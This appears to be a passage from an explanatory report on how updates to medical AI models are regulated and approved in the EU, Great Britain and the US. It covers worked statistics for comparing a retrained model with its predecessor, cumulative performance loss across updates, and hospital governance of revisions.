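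Article 43(4) removes only the need for a new assessment under the AI Act, whereas a US PCCP replaces an application under device law. The manufacturer's duty to involve the notified body under the MDR remains, so a manufacturer could describe its retraining in advance, follow the description exactly, and still have to wait for approval.

The AI Act also gives less detail than the FDA about what a plan should contain, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's modification protocol. A manufacturer could probably reuse much of its US plan, but the notified body would have to decide whether it was adequate.

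### The dates after the digital omnibus

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In 2026 the EU changed the dates of those stages through the "digital omnibus" on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amended Article 113 sets 2 August 2028 as the application date for high-risk AI in products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among those products. MDCG 2025-6 still gives the previous date, 2 August 2027. For the next 20 months, then, a manufacturer revising medical AI in the EU has to apply only the device-law test.

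Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to products already on the market by the application date only if their design later changes significantly. Significant change in design is a third term for an important revision, and the Act does not define it. A hospital could keep using an old diagnostic model after August 2028 without the Act's high-risk rules applying to it, until the manufacturer retrained the model heavily enough to trigger them. Manufacturers therefore have an incentive to release their largest revisions before that date, and perhaps to hold back useful ones afterwards.

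### Proposals that are not yet law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published on 16 December 2025, would simplify the medical device regulations and amend Annex I of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the device regulations would move from Section A to Section B of the annex. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation to apply them.

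Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not accept this when they negotiated the omnibus. Under their agreement of 7 May 2026, medical devices would stay in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes a narrower compromise, under which the Commission can use implementing acts to limit AI Act requirements where device law already has similar ones.

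The Commission's proposal to simplify the device regulations is still going through the legislature. Under the proposal, notified bodies would sort changes into three groups, as Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains. The manufacturer could make some changes without notifying the notified body beforehand and others without waiting for its approval. The rest would still need approval first. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a change control plan.

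Bristows' *European Commission proposes dramatic simplification overhaul* says that plan would let the manufacturer make pre-approved changes to the device or its quality management system without asking the notified body again. This is broader than a US PCCP, which covers only changes to the device. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that the aim was to make software changes easier, including changes to AI.

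This would fill the gap that Article 43(4) leaves, because a manufacturer could plan a revision in advance under both laws. But Baker McKenzie expects a delay while notified bodies rewrite their procedures and contracts.

In the latest step, on 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, the committee wants certain updates to stop triggering a full repeat of the conformity assessment. It also wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and the MDR duplicate, and asks the Commission to write rules for AI devices through delegated acts. The committee wants healthcare institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, which could give hospitals new duties.

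The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow. The AI Act's treatment of medical devices could therefore change again before its high-risk rules apply to them.

### Great Britain's older rules

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding law in Great Britain and place duties on the manufacturer. Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI* explains that they are still based on the old EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations. In Great Britain, the manufacturer must notify its Approved Body, the equivalent of an EU notified body, of significant changes, as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained in 2023.

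The threshold for a significant change is even less clear in Great Britain than in the EU. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 meeting, acknowledges that Great Britain has no formal guidance on what counts as significant for AI.

Many revisions never reach a UK Approved Body, because Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE mark. A British hospital may therefore install a revision that a notified body in another country has approved but no British body has assessed. The trade association ABHI points out that CE-marked devices go through EU scrutiny before sale, but that the EU and the UK have no formal system for sharing later safety data.

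Other products have no outside assessor. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports an official commission's finding that manufacturers have themselves declared many AI devices to be Class I. The manufacturer of such a device decides alone whether a revision is safe to release, but must still comply with the Regulations, including post-sale monitoring duties that the government recently strengthened.

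The MHRA supports predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), but so far only as policy. The 2002 Regulations do not provide for them, so a manufacturer cannot count on one to replace reassessment. In October 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five voluntary guiding principles for manufacturers. A plan should cover a specific and limited set of changes, reflect the level of risk, rest on evidence, be transparent and take account of the device's whole life. According to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), the MHRA has committed to publishing draft guidance on PCCPs by December 2026.

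### What the AI Airlock found

The MHRA has tested possible rules in its AI Airlock, a programme in which manufacturers work through regulatory problems with the agency, Approved Bodies and the National Health Service (NHS). Managing revisions was one of the three themes of the second phase, which received 51 applications, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

At the February workshop, participants tried a draft flowchart for deciding whether a change is significant. It starts with the intended purpose, then covers the product and its model, and ends with the effect of the change and the regulatory response. The workshop report records opinions and is not MHRA policy. Nobody measured whether different people using the flowchart would reach the same answer.

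Participants agreed that extending a tool from adults to children would probably be a significant change, and they took much the same view of extending it from professionals to the public. Training on more data from a population in which the manufacturer has already validated the tool might not be significant, depending on the validation. Participants were more worried about revisions that reduce human oversight and about seemingly minor changes to the screen that alter how people read a result, such as moving a decimal point.

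Participants also discussed how small revisions can add up to what is effectively a different device. They wanted PCCPs to track the total effect of revisions against specific performance measures and to state when it requires reassessment, but they did not agree on that threshold.

Three products showed how hard it can be to define the limits of a plan:

- DeepX AI's Dermosight helps to triage suspected skin cancers in pharmacies. UK datasets contain few images of darker skin, so the model may perform worse for those patients. Participants supported, in principle, plans that allow retraining to close such gaps, within set performance limits. They did not settle whether images from abroad or synthetic images would be acceptable evidence.
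- NHS Safe Summarisation uses a large language model to summarise patient records. Participants thought a plan might cover small changes to prompts, but that switching to a different version of the foundation model (the general-purpose model underneath) would usually need reassessment.
- Eye2Gene analyses retinal scans to help identify inherited eye disease. As researchers link more genes to these diseases, a fixed set of test cases becomes less representative of what the tool is for. Replacing those cases changes the standard that the plan relied on, much as a new reference standard took the FDA's hypothetical ventilator software outside its plan.

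Participants also thought that a plan should exclude any change whose effects the manufacturer cannot monitor. This condition would be hard to meet for rare diseases, because a hospital might see few patients and wait a long time for the genetic test that shows whether the tool was right.

The wider phase 2 report, published in June 2026, similarly found that the type of change alone cannot determine its regulatory significance, as quoted in BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*, a company press release. An assessor also has to consider who uses the tool, how independently it acts and where. That seems right, but it makes it difficult to write a simple list of permitted and forbidden revisions.

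### The national commission's recommendations

The finding about Class I devices came from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body that the MHRA set up in September 2025. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. It concluded that AI models need timely updates to stay safe and that the current framework does not make this easy. Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports that the Commission recommended wider use of PCCPs.

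The commission also proposed authorising new models in stages, starting with close supervision and tight restrictions. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. It is unclear whether a manufacturer that replaced most of an established model would have to return to the first stage.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and committed to legislative reform, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon stresses that this did not immediately change the law. The MHRA plans to consult by spring 2027 on how to classify software and AI, which could affect revisions as much as the guidance on PCCPs will. If products move out of Class I, their manufacturers will have to involve an Approved Body in significant revisions for the first time.

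A full implementation plan is also due by spring 2027, with a preliminary version expected by the end of 2026, according to Gazeta News' *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026).

The commission recommended that hospitals use contracts that set out which risk controls and regulatory commitments each side is responsible for. Participants in the Airlock workshop had already noted that NHS safety standards, which also require a clinical safety officer, put strong duties on the organisation using a tool, while device law concentrates on the manufacturer. They were unsure who would be responsible for keeping a service running if an update had to be reversed.

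### One retrained chest X-ray model

Suppose a manufacturer sells a tool that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The manufacturer retrains the model on 200,000 more images from the kinds of hospital it already serves. The new version finds 92% of nodules, up from 89%, but wrongly marks 9% of clear images, up from 8%. The patients, the users and the intended use stay the same.

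| How the tool is on sale | What the manufacturer must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU, with an MDR certificate | Follow its notified body's change procedure, and wait for approval if the change is significant | Binding law, with details in the notified body's procedures and contract |
| EU, with a certificate under the old directives | Get full MDR certification first if the design change is significant | Binding law; MDCG 2020-3 is non-binding guidance |
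| EU, once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to the tool | Also check for a substantial modification | Binding law that does not apply until August 2028 |
| Great Britain, through an Approved Body | Notify the Approved Body if the change is significant | Binding law |
| Great Britain, with a CE mark | Follow the EU procedure for changes | Binding EU law, whose assessment Great Britain accepts |
| Great Britain, self-declared as Class I | Assess the change itself | Binding law, with no outside approval |

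A notified body would have good reason to treat this retraining as significant. The model finds more cancers but also produces more false marks, and the notified body has not assessed that balance. The Airlock participants might have been more lenient, because the manufacturer has already validated the tool in the population the new images come from. But they also wanted to know how performance changed in subgroups, and a loss of accuracy in a subgroup such as patients with scarred lungs would not show up in the overall figures.

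Under the AI Act, retraining the same model may or may not be a substantial modification. It is not one if the manufacturer described the retraining at the initial assessment and kept to that description. Otherwise, the retraining is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, since the intended purpose has not changed. The manufacturer could argue that a more sensitive model still meets every requirement. A notified body might reply that 200,000 new images need checking against the Act's rules on training data.

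The new version could therefore reach a hospital in Leeds well before one in Lyon if the manufacturer sells the tool in Britain as a Class I device. If the manufacturer instead sells it there under a CE mark backed by a notified body's certificate, both hospitals would depend on the same approval. The Leeds hospital can usually tell which applies from the product's label. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies the body that assessed the device, and a self-declared Class I device normally has no such number.

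## Testing a revision against the version it replaces

A new version of a model can be better on average and still miss patients whom the old version caught. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version gave the top score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. The net gain of 47 came from 58 cancers that rose to the top score and 11 that lost it. For three of those 11, both radiologists had independently rated the images as suspicious.

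The newer version did no better on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. The old version gave the top score to 90 of 200, and the newer version gave it to 89, adding 23 and dropping 24. The newer version also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily (963 of 3,071, up from 774). The study was retrospective, so it could not measure how the update would have changed radiologists' decisions.

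*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of language models on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. On one programming test, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and their successors failed 10 to 17 of those. They also tried to predict the flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, but no signal worked best for every task and update. None of these tests was clinical, but the result suggests that an approver cannot rely on such signals to predict flips and needs to see both versions run on the same cases.

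Updating other software in the hospital can have the same effect on a model that has not itself changed. *The impact of updated imaging software* tested models that identify malignant breast lesions from a type of ultrasound that measures stiffness. After an update to the imaging software, two models improved, one of them from an AUROC of 0.902 to 0.941, but a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A hospital using the third model would have had reason to delay the update.

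In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the developer's third and fourth updates each improved accuracy further on retesting. Both updates also added new kinds of finding, such as skin thickening, so an approver would want separate results for those.

### What an approver should have

The FDA's guidance on PCCPs gives the fullest official account of this evidence. It only makes recommendations to manufacturers, although the law lets the FDA require a PCCP to include performance requirements. A hospital's oversight committee can ask its supplier for the same evidence.

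FDA recommends that manufacturers keep test cases away from the model's developers and supplement or replace old cases with newer ones as patients and care change. When the test set changes, the manufacturer needs to rerun the earlier versions on it, because scores from different test sets can't be compared fairly.

The manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria before testing. If it chose them afterwards, it could pick whichever measure happened to improve. The guidance includes questions about the clinical considerations behind the criteria and how the criteria compare with those for the authorised device.

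It calls for results in high-risk subgroups and on difficult cases, as well as comparisons with the original and latest versions. Errors in the reference standard may not be independent of the device's errors. If the clinicians who set the standard had seen the old version's output, they might have repeated some of its mistakes, and the new version would be marked wrong where it corrected them.

### A patient monitor with fewer false alarms

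One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when vital signs suggest a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must raise significantly fewer false alarms than the original, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop that still counts as no worse. The agency leaves the numbers blank, so the ones here are invented.

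Suppose the test set contains 1,000 true events and the margin is 3 percentage points. The old version detects 900 events and the new one detects 895:

| | New version detects | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old version misses | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

To compare the versions, score each event +1 if only the new version detects it, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference in sensitivity:

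(20 − 25) / 1,000 = −0.005, or −0.5 points

Another sample of patients would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between samples. It is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of events:

√(45/1,000 − 0.005²) / √1,000 ≈ 0.0067, or 0.67 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. Its lower limit is −0.5 − (1.96 × 0.67), or about −1.8 points. The new version might be 1.8 points worse, but a loss of 3 points is hard to reconcile with the data, so the new version meets the sensitivity criterion. With this rule, a version that was truly 3 points worse would pass about 2.5% of the time.

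The test is this precise because both versions were tested on the same events. If the manufacturer had used two separate groups of 1,000, with the same detection rates, the standard error would have doubled to about 1.36 points. The lower limit would then have been about −3.2, and the new version would have failed.

The number of events matters too. With 200 events, four gained and five lost, the difference would still be −0.5 points, but the lower limit would be about −3.4. The new version would fail a 3-point margin because the test was too small to rule out a larger loss, not because it had been shown to be worse. A hospital where 30 patients deteriorate each week would need about 33 weeks to collect 1,000 events. Local validation, in which a hospital tests a tool on its own patients, can therefore catch a large failure before an update, but it will rarely confirm that a new version is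 within a 3-point margin unless the hospital has old records to test on.

For the Norwegian interval cancers, with 23 gained and 24 lost out of 200, the same arithmetic gives a difference of −0.5 points and a lower limit of about −7. The result would therefore not satisfy a 3-point margin, even though the two totals, 90 and 89, are almost identical.

An approver should also check which patients account for the 25 lost detections. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 events were in patients with pacemakers, who account for 20 of the losses and only two of the gains. Sensitivity has fallen by 18 points for them and risen by 1.4 points for everyone else, but the overall change is still −0.5 points and the new version still passes. The 3-point margin would be hard to apply to each subgroup. With 100 events and the original rate of disagreement, the estimate could be off by about 4 points in either direction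 by chance alone, so even a harmless revision would usually fail. The manufacturer could set a wider margin for small groups or collect more cases from them.

### How large a loss to allow

A margin of 3 percentage points in sensitivity allows up to 30 more missed events per 1,000 true events. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous a missed event is and how much staff would gain from fewer false alarms. The approver can use statistics to check whether a version meets the margin, but choosing the margin is a clinical judgement. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify their criteria but does not suggest a figure.

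Published margins can be generous. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used a 5% margin when it compared Google's mammography model with the first radiologist to read each scan. If that means percentage points, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the reader correctly clears) could have fallen from 95.2% to nearly 90.2% and still passed, adding almost 50 false positives for every 1,000 women without cancer. Specificity actually fell to 94.3%, and the model found considerably more cancers.

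That study also shows a limit of testing on stored data. The model had passed a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services, but when the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that they had to recalibrate its threshold.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the monitor's manufacturer makes five revisions and compares each only with the version before it. The criterion allows each revision to lose up to 3 percentage points of sensitivity, so sensitivity could fall from 90% to 75% without any revision failing its test.

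That is the worst case, and five in a row would be very unlikely because a version that was truly 3 points worse would rarely pass. Smaller losses are more of a concern because, in a test like the one above, a version that was truly 1.5 points worse would pass about 60% of the time, and five such losses would add up to 7.5 points.

Comparing each version with the original prevents this by limiting the total loss to 3 points. But if the third version raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%, the fourth could drop to 88% and still count as no worse than the original. The FDA's advice to compare against both the original and the version being replaced therefore makes sense.

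This gradual decline is called "bio-creep", after a similar problem in trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for medical AI, with a manufacturer that kept proposing new models and different policies for approving them. To pass a comparison, a model had to be no more than 5 points worse in either sensitivity or specificity and better in at least one of them. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

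In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures alternated. Every step looked like a reasonable trade, but two steps together made the model worse on both. In another, proposals improved for a while and then worsened and improved in turn. In a third, the manufacturer simply retrained the same kind of model on more and more data. The average sensitivity of the final approved model was:

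| Approval policy | Each proposal slightly worse | Proposals improve and worsen in turn | Retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |

In the first simulation, comparing revisions only with the latest version let performance decline, and refusing every update was the safest approach. Comparing only with the original did badly in the second simulation, and refusing every update was by far the worst approach in the third.

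The policy in the last row is one of two remedies that Feng and colleagues propose. It counts an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, and it keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any 15-round window. To do this, it gives the manufacturer a budget of permitted error. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part returns when the test leaves the window. The other remedy also returns some of the budget when a new model proves clearly superior, so a manufacturer that makes real improvements can get more of them approved.

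In the retraining simulation, the error-limiting policy reached almost the same final sensitivity as the others, but its caution meant it got there later. Averaged over the whole period, the model's sensitivity would have been 82.5% under this policy, 84.0% under comparison with the latest version, and 92.2% if the manufacturer had released every revision without testing. Releasing everything works well only when nearly every proposed revision is good.

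These policies also assume a fairly stable population. In a simulation where the better model changed from one period to the next, the error-limiting policy ended with 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses how to approve updates while the population shifts. The 2019 paper suggests that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. This research does not bind manufacturers or hospitals, and its results come from simulated models rather than products in use.

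### Too many tests

Even a good test sometimes approves a harmful revision. If a manufacturer tests 20 revisions that are each exactly 3 points worse, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰).

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 2.5% across 20 tests, each test can have an error rate of at most 0.125%. The confidence interval must then extend about 3 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.96. The monitor's new version would still pass, with a lower limit of about −2.5 points, but a revision with a slightly worse result would not.

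Reusing one test set creates a further problem, because the developer learns a little about the test cases from every result. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits this. Several of the authors worked at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's position. The simulated developer starts with a perfect model, so every change makes it worse. The developer proposes 50 changes, tests each on the same 100 cases, and whenever a change passes, pushes the model further in that direction.

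Without correction for repeated testing, this developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, AUROC had fallen by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

The proposed remedy tells the developer only whether a revision passed, not its score. It divides the permitted error among the possible tests and carries over whatever an approved revision leaves unused to later tests, which makes it less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It can also account for the tendency of successive versions to be similar, especially if the developer writes down in advance how it expects to retrain the model. In a second simulation, with 15 rounds of mostly beneficial retraining, the Bonferroni correction approved two revisions on average, and the best of the new methods approved 5.5. The ranking was the same in a test that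 used real intensive-care records to retrain a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure, but the differences were smaller.

The FDA's guidance does not limit repeated attempts, so an approver should ask how many revisions, including failed ones, the manufacturer has already tested on the same cases.

### Labelling only the disagreements

A test also needs labels, meaning each patient's true condition. These can be expensive or slow to get, because a specialist may have to review each scan or the hospital may have to wait months for a diagnosis. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) proposes a method called DISCERN that needs labels only for cases where the old and new versions disagree. If both versions give a patient the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that patient cannot affect the difference between their error rates.

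The method runs both versions on the same incoming cases. It relies on a simple bound:

|Δ| ≤ B × ρ

Here Δ is the change in the average penalty for errors, ρ is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, and B is the largest penalty for a single error. If every error counts as 1, the error rate cannot rise by more than the disagreement rate. For example, two versions that disagree on 0.5% of patients cannot differ by more than 0.5 percentage points in overall accuracy.

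DISCERN first estimates ρ without labels. If the upper confidence limit for B × ρ is below the tolerance chosen in advance, it certifies the update immediately. If not, it needs labels for a random sample of the disagreements and updates its confidence interval as they arrive. Unlike the interval in the patient-monitor example, this one remains valid however often people look at it and whenever they decide to stop.

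Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point. Of 1,672 audits of updates that did no meaningful harm, 56% needed no labels. In the 163 audits where the versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case as it arrived. It flagged the update in 651 of 660 runs where the error rate had increased by at least 2 percentage points, and never flagged an update that was no worse.

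In theory, the number of labels needed is proportional to ρ²/ε², where ε is the tolerance, compared with ρ/ε² for a method that ignores disagreement. The saving is therefore greatest when the two versions are nearly the same.

None of this testing involved patients or medical data. The models classified such things as film reviews, scanned documents and everyday photographs, and there has been no clinical trial. The guarantee has several other limits that would matter in a hospital:

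- It assumes stable data. When sudden artificial shifts occurred, the 95% interval missed its target in about 16% of runs. Restarting the calculation at regular intervals reduced this to 6.5%.
- The choice of cases to label must not depend on how they turned out. A hospital that added cases because of incident reports would break this rule.
- Some labels may not exist. As Feng and colleagues point out, a test result can change what doctors and patients do. If a nurse responds to a deterioration alert and the patient recovers, it may be impossible to tell whether the alert was right.
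- It does not cover open-ended generated text, where two different answers can both be good and identical wording is rare.

DISCERN can spread its permitted error over a long series of updates. This controls the chance of wrongly certifying an update that exceeds the tolerance, but every certified update may still use up most of the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 point, ten updates, each just under 1 point worse than the last, could raise the error rate by nearly 10 points. Balachandran's argument that the method rules out bio-creep is therefore true only in a narrow sense, and a manufacturer using DISCERN would still need to compare each version with the original.

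### How agreement can hide missed patients

The bound is also easy to misread when a condition is rare. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients, 200 of whom (2%) have the condition. The old version detects 180 of them. The new version gives a different result for 80 of the 10,000 patients (0.8%).

In the worst case, all 80 patients have the condition and only the old version detects it. The new version finds 100 of the 200 patients with the condition, so sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points because results for the 9,800 patients without the condition don't change. With a tolerance of 1 point and enough patients to measure the disagreement precisely, DISCERN could certify this update without any labels.

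The mathematics is correct, but overall accuracy was the wrong measure to protect. One solution is to weight missed cases more heavily. At 2% prevalence, giving each missed case a weight of 50 and each false alarm a weight of zero makes Δ equal to the loss of sensitivity. The bound is then 50 × 0.8%, or 40 points, so the method would require labels. Ruling out a 3-point fall in sensitivity without labels would require the versions to disagree on fewer than 0.06% of patients, or six in 10,000, so most revisions will need some labels when the condition is rare.

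The approver can also count the disagreements in which the old version flagged a patient and the new one does not. Only these can reduce sensitivity, and counting them requires no labels. Here there are at most 80, so a clinician could review every record. DISCERN can give separate results for subgroups, but its guarantee covers only groups defined by the model's inputs, such as age. It cannot single out patients with the condition until someone has established who has it.

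### Generated text

Tools that produce text are harder to compare, and the evidence that their answers change between versions is less rigorous. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* put the same 12 clinical scenarios to three general-purpose chatbots in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some of the new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others were further from them. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently on the same day, so with a single answer from each date, it is impossible to tell whether a change came from the new version or from chance.

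Prompts may not transfer between model versions. *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion* (2026) reports that prompts written for GPT-4o did not work as expected with GPT-5 or needed more adjustment. It recommends keeping to one dated version and retesting whenever the model changes. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* also found different scores for models with the same name but different release dates, including two releases of Claude 3.5. An approver therefore needs more than a product name to know which model was tested.

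*Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* suggests that hospitals freeze the model version they use and test again before upgrading. The most recent group of models in the study had the highest average score, but models within each group varied so much that the paper advises against treating a recent release date as a sign of clinical quality.

For some tasks, a hospital can compare two versions by listing the facts the generated text must contain and counting how many each version includes. For a summary of a patient's record, the list might include a penicillin allergy. Running each version several times on the same records would separate real changes from random variation. Human graders need to judge tone and clarity, and they should not know which version produced which summary.

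## Human review and sign-off, at the manufacturer and in the hospital

The retrained patient monitor raised fewer false alarms than the old version but detected five fewer events per 1,000, though it still met its sensitivity criterion. Someone has to decide whether the reduction in false alarms justifies putting it into use. A device manufacturer must make that decision under binding quality rules. US hospitals have no equivalent rules, so they rely on voluntary guidance and whatever procedures their committees adopt.

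### The manufacturer's design review

The FDA's quality rules incorporate ISO 13485, so manufacturers that sell devices in the United States must by law follow the standard's procedure for design changes. This requirement applies to Class II and III devices, the higher US risk classes, and to Class I devices automated with software, which together include nearly all AI devices.

The manufacturer first determines how significant a change is for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and legal requirements. It must then review, verify and approve the change, and validate it where appropriate, before putting it into effect. Verification checks that the device meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets users' needs in its intended use. For a retrained deterioration alert, verification might confirm that the new version reaches the required sensitivity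 on the test set. Validation might examine whether the nurses it pages can reach patients in time to help. In its review, the manufacturer must also consider devices already in hospitals and its existing risk analysis.

Design reviews must include representatives of the functions concerned with the stage under review, along with other specialists. For the alert, these would probably be data scientists, software engineers, and risk and regulatory staff. The standard doesn't specifically require a clinician, so the manufacturer decides whether a nurse or doctor is a necessary specialist.

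The requirement for independent design review has become less explicit. Until February 2026, FDA regulations required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 has no such rule for design reviews. It instead requires top management to ensure that the people who manage, perform and verify work affecting quality have the independence they need. A small manufacturer could now argue more easily that its project team can review its own retraining of a model. A hospital facing a major update could ask whether anyone outside the development team reviewed it.

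The EU's Medical Device Regulation also requires each manufacturer to have a named person responsible for regulatory compliance, who ensures that the company checks devices under its quality management system before release. That person is responsible for whether the company followed its procedures, a narrower question than whether the new version is better for patients.

### Clinical safety officers in England

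In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them. The NHS issued both under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and treats them as mandatory. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, to oversee their clinical risk work. Each must also keep a log of the ways the system could harm patients and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

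Both standards require the organisation to repeat this process when the system changes. If the invented hospital were in England, the manufacturer's officer would consider how retraining the alert could lead to missed patients wherever the product is used. The hospital's officer would consider the effect on its own wards, including whether the rapid-response nurse could cope with more pages.

The standards cover health IT generally, so they can apply to a note-drafting tool that device law does not cover. But they were not written for AI, and they set no limit on how much performance a new version may lose. A clinical safety officer without statistical training would need help to judge a supplier's test results.

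### What the Joint Commission guidance asks of hospitals

No US rule requires a hospital to appoint such an officer. The closest equivalent is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. It is voluntary guidance for hospitals rather than manufacturers, and it includes no procedure for approving revisions.

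The guidance asks each hospital to have a formal governance structure, which can be part of an existing committee. At least one designated person should have relevant technical expertise, ideally in AI. Other members could include people from executive leadership, clinical practice, IT, compliance, cybersecurity and safety reporting, and people who reflect the needs of patients and staff. The group helps select AI tools and manage them throughout their use. The hospital's board should receive regular updates on AI use, its results and any potential adverse events. The guidance does not ask the board to approve individual tools or revisions.

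Monitoring should depend on risk, so the hospital first assesses how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. A deterioration alert would therefore need more frequent checks than a scheduling tool.

The guidance addresses model revisions in two places. Hospitals should set up channels with suppliers so that the people monitoring a tool hear about model changes that "might require an unplanned performance check". Hospitals should also treat a major loss of performance after an update as a patient safety event. The guidance does not specify whether the unplanned check should happen before the new version reaches patients, or who could stop the update if the results were poor.

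Voluntary guidance can have legal consequences. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen explain in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that US courts hold hospitals and physicians to a standard of reasonable care, and that guidance from reputable organisations can inform that standard. A physician facing a malpractice claim might cite the guidance to argue that checking the tool was the hospital's job. When they wrote, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of its accreditation requirements, though the National Law Review expected the guidance to influence those requirements in future.

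### The playbooks and the certificate

On 27 May 2026, CHAI released more detailed playbooks, also voluntary, in eight areas, including AI policy, organisational structures and supplier management. CHAI (2026) reports that more than 150 people working on health AI contributed to them.

*AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a CHAI presentation for New York health centres, summarises CHAI's playbooks. The playbook on structures covers decision rights (who may decide what) and escalation paths. The AI lifecycle playbook covers review before deployment, monitoring, and criteria for taking a tool out of service. "Version control & change management" appears under AI policy, next to the drafting and periodic review of policies, so it may refer to versions of the hospital's policy rather than versions of a model. CHAI also has a risk tool that lists model updates as a technology risk.

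A week later, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary programme that certifies hospitals and health systems, not AI products. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the programme's standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

A Joint Commission representative told Healthcare Dive that the organisation had tried not to be too prescriptive and had made changes after asking hospitals how much work certification would involve. Hospitals can choose how to apply the principles, which makes certification more practical for those with few staff but also means that two certified hospitals could handle the same retrained model very differently. A patient or supplier would have to ask the hospital to find out who approves revisions.

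### More specific advice from the cybersecurity side

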